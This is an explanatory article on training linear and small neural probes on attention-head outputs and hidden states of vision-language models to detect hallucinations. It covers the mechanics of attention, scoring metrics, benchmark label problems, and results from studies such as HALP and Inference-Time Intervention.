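# Probing attention heads in vision-language models for truthfulness, and what linear probes can show

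## Vision-language models, attention heads and probes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text. Given a photograph and the question "Is there a dog in the image?", it writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some answers don't match the image. For example, the model can answer "yes" when the photograph shows an empty sofa, or describe a bench in a street that has none. Researchers call content grounded if the image supports it and a hallucination if it doesn't.

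Truthfulness probing is one way to catch such errors. A researcher runs the model, records some of its internal values (activations), and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict from them whether the answer is grounded. Many recent probes use activations from attention heads, the units that carry information from one token to another, and these probes often predict errors well. Whether their success reveals anything about what information the model has depends on what a head's activations contain and what a probe's score measures.

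### From photograph to answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a convenient example. It is small and old by the standards of late 2026, but anyone can download its weights, its design is simple, and many probing papers still report results for it. It has a vision encoder, a projector and a language decoder. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, with variations, as the general pattern of modern VLMs.

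Suppose the photograph shows a living room. The encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It takes the photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the encoder has 24 layers, and *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that it outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The patches exchange information within the encoder, so the vector for a patch of carpet may already contain information about the sofa beside it.

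The language decoder can't use these vectors directly, because it works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The projector, a two-layer network, converts each patch vector to that width. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix instead. Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, on 558,000 captioned images, and keeps the encoder and language model fixed. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the aim of this stage as producing visual embeddings that the language model can work with. The second stage trains the projector and language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and responses. After training, the language model can process the 576 "visual tokens" in the same sequence as the words of the question.

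The decoder is Vicuna-7B, a chat model with 32 layers. It receives some fixed opening text, the visual tokens, and then the tokens of "Is there a dog in the image?" For every token, each layer takes in a vector of 4,096 numbers and outputs a revised one, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. It normally writes "Yes" if "Yes" has the highest probability. That probability depends on both the image and the language prior, which is what the model would answer from the text alone.

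### What one attention head computes

Within a decoder layer, information moves between tokens only through the attention heads. The layer's other component, the feed-forward unit, works on each token separately. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 heads in each layer, and each head has three learned matrices of its own. They turn every incoming hidden state x into three shorter vectors of 128 numbers:

query q = xW_Q, key k = xW_K, value v = xW_V

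Loosely, the query at the current token describes the kind of token the head should draw on, the key at each token describes what kind that token is, and the value is the content that the head copies when query and key match. Stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V, and the whole head comes down to two lines (leaving out the encoding of word order):

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

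O = AV

Here d is 128. Each entry of QKᵀ is the dot product of one query with one key, and it is large when the two vectors point the same way. A sum of 128 products tends to be large in magnitude, so dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each token's weights are positive and sum to 1. A mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero, so a head draws only on the current token and earlier ones. A holds the attention weights, and O holds the head outputs, one vector of 128 numbers for each token.

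The two can tell different stories, as a small case with three tokens and two-dimensional values makes plain. Let the scores be 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Let the values be (0.1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 2). The output is then

0.67 × (0.1, 0) + 0.24 × (3, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 2) ≈ (0.80, 0.42)

Two thirds of the attention goes to the first token, but that token contributes almost nothing to the output because its value vector is so short. A heat map of A laid over the photograph would show where the head attends, but not what information it passes to the output.

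After this step the layer joins its 32 head outputs end to end, which gives 4,096 numbers again, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the hidden state. The feed-forward unit then adds its own contribution. After that, nobody can tell from the hidden state which head contributed what. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, therefore record O before the multiplication, and they describe it as the "raw, disentangled information flow". The heads are disentangled from one another at that point, but visual and linguistic information may still be mixed inside any one head, since the hidden states that feed a head in layer 20 have already passed through 19 earlier layers.

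For each token, the attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B output 131,072 numbers in total (32 layers × 32 heads × 128 numbers per head), while the final hidden state has 4,096. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) list both sizes together when they compare detectors in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*. A probe with 131,072 inputs and a few thousand labelled answers to learn from can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has fewer heads, with 28 in each of its 28 layers. In the newer Qwen3.5-9B, only 8 of the 32 layers use full attention, with 16 heads in each.

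### Training a probe and scoring it

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes under that name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier at each layer of image-classification networks to predict the image's class from that layer's activations, without altering the network. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 at the last block.

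A layer can't add information about the image that the pixels lacked, so Alain and Bengio interpret a probe's score as a measure of how easily a linear classifier can use the information. They give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains the whole picture in a form that a person couldn't quickly recognise. They also found that in a small network for recognising handwritten digits, random weights were enough to reduce the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. A good probe score therefore doesn't by itself establish that the network learned anything about the label.

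The usual linear probe is logistic regression. It takes the activations x, gives each number a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w·x + b

Training chooses w and b so that the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. It does this by minimising the average of −log p over hallucinated examples and −log(1 − p) over grounded ones, often with a penalty on large weights. This problem has no false minima where training could get stuck. A probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 parameters, compared with the model's seven billion. Some researchers, including Kogilathota and colleagues, also use "probe" for small neural networks with several layers, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can.

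Take a toy model with activations of two numbers, and suppose training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 then divides the plane, and the probe flags everything on one side of it as hallucinated. Seven new answers might come out like this:

| Answer | Activations | True label | z | p(hallucinated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | hallucinated | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| B | (1.5, 0.5) | hallucinated | 1.5 | 0.82 |
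| C | (1, 0.5) | grounded | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D | (0.5, 1) | hallucinated | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| E | (0.5, 1.5) | grounded | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| F | (0, 1) | grounded | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| G | (0, 2) | grounded | −3.0 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags A, B and C. It gets five of the seven cases right, with one false alarm (C) and one miss (D). Accuracy depends on the threshold, so most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random hallucinated case scores above a random grounded one. Here there are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs, and the probe orders all of them correctly except D and C, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. Random scoring would get 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score grounded cases above hallucinated ones.

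AUROC does not depend on how rare hallucinations are, but their rarity matters a good deal to anyone who has to act on the alarms. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flags. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision over all levels of recall. A common way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each hallucinated case. Here the precision is 1/1 at A, 2/2 at B and 3/4 at D, which averages to 0.92, coincidentally the same as the AUROC. If the table held ten copies of every grounded answer, hallucinations would make up 3 of 43 cases. The AUROC would stay at 0.92, since the proportion of correctly ordered pairs would not change. But ten false alarms would now rank between B and D, so the precision at D would drop to 3/13 and the AUPRC to 0.74.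 The chance level for AUPRC would also fall, because it is roughly the share of positive cases, which is 0.43 before the copying and 0.07 after. An AUPRC therefore means little without that share and without knowing which class counts as positive.

### Four benchmarks

Probe studies mostly take their labelled examples from four sources. The most common is POPE, which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It consists entirely of questions like the one about the dog: "Is there a chair in the image?" The photographs come from COCO, a large public collection in which people have marked 80 kinds of object. For each of 500 photographs there are three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, so half the correct answers are "yes". The absent objects come from three sampling methods:

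- random, where any absent object will do;
- popular, which takes the absent objects most frequent in the whole collection;
- adversarial, which takes the absent objects that most often appear together with what the photograph does show.

Each method yields 3,000 questions, 9,000 in all. Li and colleagues included the harder settings because they had found that 42% to 55% of the objects that four VLMs hallucinated in captions were among the ten most common in COCO. The accuracy of InstructBLIP, the best model they tested, fell from 89% on random questions to 81% on popular and 74% on adversarial ones. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every setting, so its accuracy on this balanced test was barely better than guessing. LLaVA-1.5-7B does much better. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 87.3 on random questions, 86.1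 on popular and 84.2 on adversarial ones. A model that always answers "yes" would get 66.7. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a larger version of POPE, with 27,000 questions, that adds images from two other datasets.

POPE tests only whether objects are present. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built *AMBER* to cover attributes and relations as well, with questions such as whether the dog is running or whether two objects touch. It has 1,004 images and 14,216 yes/no questions: 4,924 on existence, 7,628 on attributes and 1,664 on relations. The images come from COCO's test set, which has no public annotations, and from a free photo library, to avoid pictures that the models had trained on. Every existence question asks about an absent object, so the correct answer is always "no", and a probe trained on those questions would have the same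 labels for "the answer is wrong" and "the answer is yes".

M-HalDetect, introduced by Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, covers longer text. They had InstructBLIP write four detailed descriptions for each of 4,000 COCO images, and ten annotators marked segments of these 16,000 texts as accurate, inaccurate, analysis (subjective interpretation) or unsure. Words left unmarked count as accurate. Zhang and colleagues count about a quarter of the segments as hallucinated. The labels apply to InstructBLIP's sentences, so using them on LLaVA requires running LLaVA over text that another model wrote. The labels are also coarse. *HalLoc* (2025) points out that a segment can mix hallucinated words with accurate ones, and instead provides 155,000 samples with labels for individual tokens.

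The last source is COCO itself. A researcher has the VLM caption a sample of the photographs and checks the captions automatically with CHAIR, a method that Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) set out in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program picks out the nouns, maps synonyms onto COCO's 80 objects ("player" becomes "person"), and looks each one up in the annotations and in captions that people wrote for the same image. Two ratios follow:

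CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

One captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture without a bench. One of the three objects in the caption is absent, so CHAIR_i is 0.33 and CHAIR_s is 1. The method takes little compute, but it checks only 80 objects and misses other errors, such as a wrong colour or action. Its scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8% when they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". Probe researchers mostly borrow CHAIR's look-up step to label individual nouns or whole sentences as hallucinated.

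In the *Role-Break* experiments, the best detector for the model Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.98 on both AUROC and AUPRC on POPE, where the classes are balanced. On COCO captions, where hallucinated nouns are a small minority, the same detector had an AUROC of 0.97 but an AUPRC of 0.83. All four benchmarks draw at least some of their pictures from COCO, so good results on all four are less independent than they look.

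### Why researchers look inside the model

The simplest detector needs no probe. It flags an answer when the model gave its words a low probability. This hardly works for captions. *Role-Break* tested six VLMs on M-HalDetect and COCO captions, and average word probability had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, which is close to guessing. A sentence about a bench that isn't in the image can still be highly probable because it is fluent English.

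The evidence against using output confidence on yes/no questions is weaker than probe papers tend to suggest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the same team measured an AUROC of 0.93 from the probability of the answer token alone, against 0.97 for their own detector. Zhang and colleagues report only 0.64 for a baseline of the same name, on the same model and benchmark. Presumably the two teams computed it differently. If the higher figure is right, a probe can add little on POPE.

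A probe reuses numbers that the VLM computes anyway, whereas checking an answer with outside tools can take a chain of further large models. A probe can even run before the VLM starts its answer. Kogilathota and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the question and reached an AUROC of 0.93 with Gemma-3-12B, so a system could in principle decline to answer or pass the question to a stronger model. However, someone who can reach a VLM only through a company's interface can't probe its attention heads, because the interface shows only the text and perhaps some probabilities.

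## What a truthfulness probe is trained to predict

A probe learns to predict its training labels, so the meaning of its score depends on what those labels represent. Papers on "truthfulness" use labels for at least four things: whether a statement is true, whether the image supports it, whether the model's answer is correct, and whether the model is likely to err on a given input. These coincide on easy examples. If a photograph plainly shows a dog and the model answers "yes" when asked about one, the answer is true, supported by the image and correct, and the model was probably unlikely to err. Identifying which target a probe has learned requires harder examples, where the labels can differ.

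### Four targets

Whether a statement is true depends on what it says and on the world. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) reviews text-only work in which classifiers predict from hidden states whether a statement is true, regardless of whether the model wrote the statement or only read it.

Whether a statement is grounded depends on one image. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes two ways a caption can fail to be grounded. In an intrinsic hallucination, the image shows that the object is absent, as when a caption mentions a dog on a visibly empty sofa. In an extrinsic hallucination, the image doesn't show whether the object is there, as when a caption mentions a dog lying behind the sofa, so the caption might be true.

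Correctness applies to an answer that the model has actually given, and in practice it means agreement with a reference answer. Risk applies to the input, before there is any answer. Miftakhova and Zaytsev define it as

p*(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

where x is the prompt (for a VLM, the image and the question), p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and the last term is 1 for incorrect answers and 0 for correct ones. Suppose the model answers "dog" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with probability 0.4, and the animal is a dog. The risk is 0.4 whichever answer comes out. A correctness probe should score the two answers differently, whereas a risk probe has only one score to give.

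Four awkward cases separate the targets:

| Case | True? | Grounded? | Scored as correct? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow", for a banana, guessed without looking | yes | yes | yes | low |
| A moth's native range, correctly stated | yes | no | yes | depends on what the model has learned |
| "No broccoli", where annotators mistook parsley for broccoli | yes | yes | no | too high if measured against the wrong label |
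| "A hat", for the contents of a closed box | unknown | no | no | high for any model that guesses |

The guessed answer "banana" counts as correct under every target, because none of the targets depends on whether the model used the image. Before training any probes, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, replaced each image with a white canvas and dropped the question if any of their four VLMs still answered correctly. Together with a filter for yes/no and either/or questions, this reduced the set from 10,700 questions to 6,979.

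In the moth example, which comes from the same work, a VLM agreed that the insect in the photograph was a pale tussock moth but said it was native to the East Coast of North America instead of Asia and Europe. The photograph doesn't show where the moth is native, so a strict grounding probe would have to flag the right answer as well as the wrong one. A correctness probe should flag only the wrong one.

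Wrong benchmark labels can distort what a probe learns. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people re-annotate the photographs behind POPE. Of the questions with the official answer "yes", 9.3% should have had "no" and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For the "no" questions, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. These problems matter more for training a probe than for measuring a model's accuracy, because a probe has to learn from the model's errors and a good model makes few real ones. On POPE's random questions, InternVL2.5-26B gives 98 wrong "no" answers according to the original labels, but at most 9 of them remain after the labels are corrected and the ambiguous questions removed. Its wrong "yes" answers rise from 60 to 111. A probe trained on the original labels would therefore have learned from mostly spurious "misses". *DASH* (2025) also reports that 22.6% of the images behind current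 VLMs' remaining false positives on POPE are ambiguous.

In the closed-box example, the right response is that the picture doesn't show what is inside. That response makes no claim about the contents, so truth and grounding hardly apply to it, but a benchmark can still score it as correct. A probe may be able to predict failure on such questions from their wording alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, raise this objection to a text dataset that treats questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model. A classifier can learn to recognise those questions without learning anything about a particular model.

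### Where the labels come from

The easiest caption labels to produce come from CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against both COCO's object annotations and captions written by people. It needs both because COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables or side tables, and people who write captions leave objects out. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflates the hallucination rate. They also added a rule so that a "hot dog" wouldn't count as a dog. But the program ignores context, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, dropped "orange" from their main analysis because it so often meant the colour. Hallucinated nouns also tend to come late in a caption, so a probe can use a word's position to predict its CHAIR label. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and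 colleagues predicted the label from position alone with an AUROC of 0.83.

Human annotators can mark errors of any kind. For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2026) had 211 people mark six types of error in 6,900 outputs from twelve VLMs. Such annotation is expensive, and the marked spans are coarse, like M-HalDetect's segments. If an annotator marks "a brown dog" because the dog is black, a probe trained on the span is also trained to classify "a" and "dog" as hallucinated. The token labels in *HalLoc* avoid some of this problem and mark each type of hallucination separately.

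A language model can judge open-ended answers. Kogilathota and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, a reference answer and the VLM's answer, and told it to flag only answers that contained invented objects, contradicted the reference or were completely wrong. GPT-4 did not receive the image, so it could not check whether an object missing from the reference was actually there. The label is therefore closer to correctness than to grounding, although the paper calls it hallucination.

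GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of 200 answers. A judge could reach this rate while missing many hallucinations, because only about one answer in ten in the full dataset was hallucinated. If the sample was similar, it contained roughly 20 hallucinated answers, and a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the annotators on about 90% of the sample. If all six of GPT-4's disagreements were missed hallucinations, it would have missed nearly a third of the hallucinated answers.

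Yes/no questions don't need a judge, since a program can compare the model's answer with the answer key. The label then depends on both the model's answer and the fact, and for a biased model their effects are hard to separate. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to almost every POPE question, so nearly all its errors were about absent objects. A probe could have predicted those errors just by detecting that the object was absent.

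A single answer is also a noisy estimate of risk. Most researchers label the greedy answer, which the model produces by taking the most probable token at each step. In the dog-or-cat example, the greedy label is "no error", although the risk is 0.4. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers per question from text models and trained the probe on the share that were wrong. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.16, but training on it raised AUROC on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The increase was from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma-4-E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5-9B. They found no consistent gain for probes that run after the answer, as one would expect, because those probes predict whether one particular answer is correct. If a deployed system always gives the greedy answer, the greedy label is arguably the one its operator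 should care about.

Finally, researchers can supply the answers themselves. They append "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to another, run the model on both, and record the activations at the supplied answers. Each question then gives one right and one wrong case, so the model's bias towards "yes" no longer affects the labels. But the probe learns whether a supplied answer fits the image, and it may not work on the model's own mistakes, because a model that would have answered correctly can be in a different state when it processes a supplied error than when it makes an error itself.

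### HALP: predicting an error before there is an answer

Kogilathota and colleagues' *HALP* is the clearest example of a VLM probe trained to predict risk. They assembled 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks: 3,926 from AMBER, 2,784 from HaloQuest (adversarial questions), 1,230 from POPE, 885 from MME (mixed perception and reasoning), 617 from HallusionBench (visual illusions) and 558 from MathVista (mathematics with figures). About two thirds were yes/no questions and 7% were unanswerable. Eight VLMs, with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, answered all of them, and GPT-4 supplied the labels. An arithmetic error on a MathVista question could therefore receive the same label as a claim that an absent object is in the image.

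The team then ran each model over the image and question without letting it write anything, and took activations from three places:

- the vision encoder, averaging its output vectors over all patches of the image;
- the decoder's hidden state at the last visual token;
- the decoder's hidden state at the last token of the question, the "query token".

For the two decoder positions they recorded five layers, from the first to the last. Each probe was a small neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. With 4,096 inputs, such a network has about 2.3 million parameters, and it had 8,000 examples to learn from. The other 2,000 served for evaluation. These were the AUROCs, with decoder states from the final layer:

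| Model | Image features | Last visual token | Last query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

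(The model called LLaVA-Next-8B may really be LLaVA-1.5-7B, since the paper links to the latter's weights.)

The query token gives the best result for every model except FastVLM. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, the Molmo probe caught 80% of hallucinations, but 46% of its alarms were false, so it would still be unreliable in practice. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the threshold on the same data they used for evaluation.

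Kogilathota and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models gradually build a signal that predicts hallucination as they combine the image and the question. The results by layer fit this interpretation for some models. In Gemma-3-12B, the query-token AUROC rose from 0.72 at the earliest layer to 0.93 at the last. But in Qwen2.5-VL, Llama-3.2 and Phi-4-VL, it was already 0.86 at the earliest layer, where the model has hardly begun to combine the image and the question. A shallow cue, such as the wording of the question, seems a more likely explanation for these three models.

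### What a probe can predict without the question

A probe on image features gives the same score to every question about a photograph, because the vision encoder has no access to the question. It can't distinguish "Is there a dog?" from "Is the dog running?", even if the model gets one right and the other wrong. In the input order that Kogilathota and colleagues describe, the image comes before the question, so the decoder's mask also hides the question from the last visual token. An AUROC of 0.69, or 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL, can therefore only come from differences between images.

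One such difference is how difficult the picture is. Models presumably make more mistakes on crowded or blurred pictures. A probe that detected crowding or blur would therefore be useful, but it would be measuring a property of the picture rather than the model's reaction to the question.

The probe might also be detecting which source the image came from. Geometry diagrams look different from holiday photographs, and models fail more often on some sources than others. Suppose two benchmarks have 5,000 items each, with error rates of 2% and 18%. A probe that only told the benchmarks apart would have an AUROC of 0.72 across both, even though it couldn't predict which items within a benchmark the model gets wrong.

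It is hard to tell how much of this happened in HALP, because the paper gives no results within each benchmark. It does give results by subject area, with average error rates ranging from 6% to 47% (the highest is for questions about video sequences). These rates and the number of questions in each area imply that the subject area alone would give an AUROC of about 0.64 for an average model. That is not far below 0.69, and the subject area is often clear from the image.

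The breakdown by type of error points the same way. For questions about relations between objects, a fairly uniform group, the question-blind probe had an average AUROC of only 0.56, and for questions about attributes 0.57. It did best, at 0.76, on a leftover category that mixes arithmetic, text reading, celebrity identification and video. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are for image features or the last visual token, but neither contains the question.)

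Repeated images are another problem. Kogilathota and colleagues split the data so that each part had the same mix of error types, but they don't mention keeping all the questions about an image in the same part. Their 3,926 AMBER questions cover at most 1,004 images, an average of at least 3.9 questions per image. If they assigned questions to the two parts at random, then for a photograph with four questions, the chance that a test question's image also appeared in training is 1 − 0.2³, or over 99%. The image probe would receive the same input vector both times and could have memorised which photographs lead to errors. The standard version of POPE has the same problem on a smaller scale, with 500 photographs for 1,230 questions.

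Differences between subject areas can't fully explain the query-token result, because the probes still averaged 0.86 within the two largest areas, attribute recognition and visual understanding, which make up 60% of the data. However, each area may mix benchmarks and answer formats, and HALP has no baseline that uses only the question.

Seo and colleagues show why a probe should be compared with a question-only baseline. They trained a classifier to predict LLaMA-3-8B's errors from question embeddings produced by a small, separate text encoder. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83, while a probe on LLaMA's hidden states reached 0.89. When training and test questions came from different domains, the probe fell to 0.70 and the classifier to 0.58. They treat the gap between the two scores as the model's own contribution. Subtracting AUROCs is crude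 because the two sources of information can overlap, but it does show whether the probe outperforms a classifier that sees only the question.

A stricter control compares two answers to the same question, so features of the question alone can't help the probe tell them apart. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies this control to text models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Across different questions, 48 tokens into the reasoning, question features and token probabilities together predicted correctness as well as the hidden states did, with an AUROC of 0.68 for each. Between two answers to the same question, the hidden states still carried some information about correctness. HALP's probes can't be tested this way because they read activations before the model answers, when there is only one set for each input.

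Vo and colleagues' results give some idea of what remains, for a narrower set of questions. They sorted errors into stages by testing each VLM's behaviour. A model counted as recognising a moth if it answered "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones, a test that random answers would pass one time in sixteen. If it recognised the moth but answered the original question wrongly, they asked again with the name in the question, to see whether the model could supply the fact.

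They then trained separate probes for each stage, again using hidden states from before the model answered. States at the last visual token predicted recognition with an average AUPRC of 0.87, where chance was 0.75. When the model had recognised the subject, the same states barely predicted whether it would answer correctly (0.36, where chance was 0.30). States from the last eight tokens of the prompt did much better, at 0.63. No probe was good at distinguishing facts the model could supply when given the name from facts it couldn't. The best averaged 0.54, where chance was 0.50.

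## Probes on what attention heads output

The probes in *HALP* use a token's whole hidden state, but a probe can also use the output of a single attention head. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used such probes on text-only models, and several VLM methods have since borrowed the design.

### One probe per head

Li and colleagues took their labels from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people would answer with a common misconception. Each question comes with several true and several false answers, 5,918 in all. They ran LLaMA-7B on each question paired with each of its answers and recorded the outputs of all 1,024 heads at the last token. Because the answers came from the dataset and not from the model, the probes learned to classify statements as true or false, not to detect the model's own mistakes.

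Each head got its own logistic probe with 128 inputs. The team trained the probes on four fifths of the answers and tested them on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance. The best one, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. Always guessing "false" would get about 56%, because the dataset has more false answers than true ones. A single probe on the outputs of all 1,024 heads reached 84.4%, so the other 1,023 heads added only about one percentage point.

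The team then used the probes to change what the model wrote. They ranked the heads by accuracy and chose the top 48. While the model generated an answer, they replaced each chosen head's output o at every token with

o + ασθ

Here θ is a direction in the head's output space, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. They tried several directions and tuned α for each. The main score combines how often the answers are true with how often they are informative, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

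| Direction | True and informative (%) | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 |
| The probe's weights | 34.8 | 36.3 |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 42.3 | 45.1 |

Pushing the heads' outputs in random directions hardly changed the answers, so the gain in the last row doesn't come from just disturbing the heads. Pushing them along the probe's own weights did little better, even though that is the most direct way to make the probe rate an output as truthful. It improved the answers by only about four points, so the probes were more useful for choosing heads than for choosing a direction.

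The intervention doubled the combined score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger interventions also made "I have no comment" a more frequent answer. When every method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in LLaMA-7B's prompt did better than the intervention (49.5% against 43.5%). The intervention's gains on other question sets were small, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA.

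Li and colleagues also report a gap of about 40 points between the accuracy of the probes and the share of questions that LLaMA-7B answered truthfully. They take this as a sign that the model has information it doesn't express. But the two numbers measure different tasks, so some gap would appear even if the model expressed everything it could. The probe only has to classify an answer supplied to it, and guessing gets at least half of those right. The model has to write its own answer to a question designed to elicit a falsehood.

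VLM researchers kept the procedure but changed the labels. *ICT* (2024) adds noise to the part of the image that shows an object and trains a classifier on each head to tell the clean input from the noisy one. It then shifts the outputs of the heads whose classifiers are most accurate. High accuracy means that a head's output changes when the object becomes hard to see, not that it distinguishes true answers from false ones. *CAI* (2025) also selects heads by accuracy, but looks for those most sensitive to a request for a caption.

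Attention heads' outputs can also predict labels other than truthfulness. *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) averaged each head's output over a few examples of every class, then assigned each new input to the class with the most similar average. A small subset of heads was enough for a range of ordinary classification tasks. A model with a thousand heads may have a few that suit almost any label, so it is less surprising that a few predict hallucination.

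### Combining many small probes

*Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) tested per-head probes in the 2025 KDD Cup challenge. The challenge used CRAG-MM, a set of factual questions about photographs, many taken with smart glasses. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. The team, which came fifth, started from Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. That model answered 20.7% of the single-turn questions correctly and 73.5% wrongly, for an average score of −0.528.

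They trained 1,321 logistic probes, one for each head and one for each layer's hidden state, on activations averaged over the tokens of the answer. A language model labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. On a separate set of questions, the probes for 58 heads and 7 hidden states had an F1 score above 0.5 for recognising correct answers. The system averaged the probabilities of a correct answer predicted by these 65 probes and replaced the answer with "I don't know" unless the average exceeded 0.65. Of the 58 heads, 52 were in layers 12 to 20 of the model's 40, roughly the middle, where LLaMA-7B's best head had also been.

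With the filter, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct ones fell to 8.2%, and the system declined 87.3% of the questions. Its score rose from −0.528 to 0.036, but a system that always said "I don't know" would score 0, so declining every question would achieve almost all of that improvement without a probe. The probes did separate correct answers from wrong ones, as 65% of the answers that passed the filter were correct, compared with 22% before filtering. They also did better than a filter based on the probability of the answer's words, which never scored above −0.020.

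Averaging all 1,321 probes gave a score of 0.023. Nakamizo and colleagues had chosen both the probes and the threshold on the same questions that produced these scores, which would normally make the scores too optimistic. But the organisers' private test gave almost the same results, 0.036 and 0.034 on the two single-turn tasks.

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, developed the method further. They used three VLMs and two benchmarks, CRAG-MM and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), and again trained a logistic probe for every head and every layer. They ranked the probes by AUROC on half of the validation data and kept the 30 best heads and 10 best layers. On the other half, they added probes one at a time for as long as the AUROC improved, up to ten. A final logistic regression learned how to weight the chosen probes' predictions, a technique known as stacking.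 These are the AUROCs on CRAG-MM:

| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.787 | 0.842 | 0.744 |
| Several heads, one probe on their joined outputs | 0.795 | 0.833 | 0.734 |
| Several heads, stacked probes | 0.843 | 0.871 | 0.800 |
| Best single hidden state | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Several hidden states, stacked probes | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
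| Heads and hidden states, stacked probes | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

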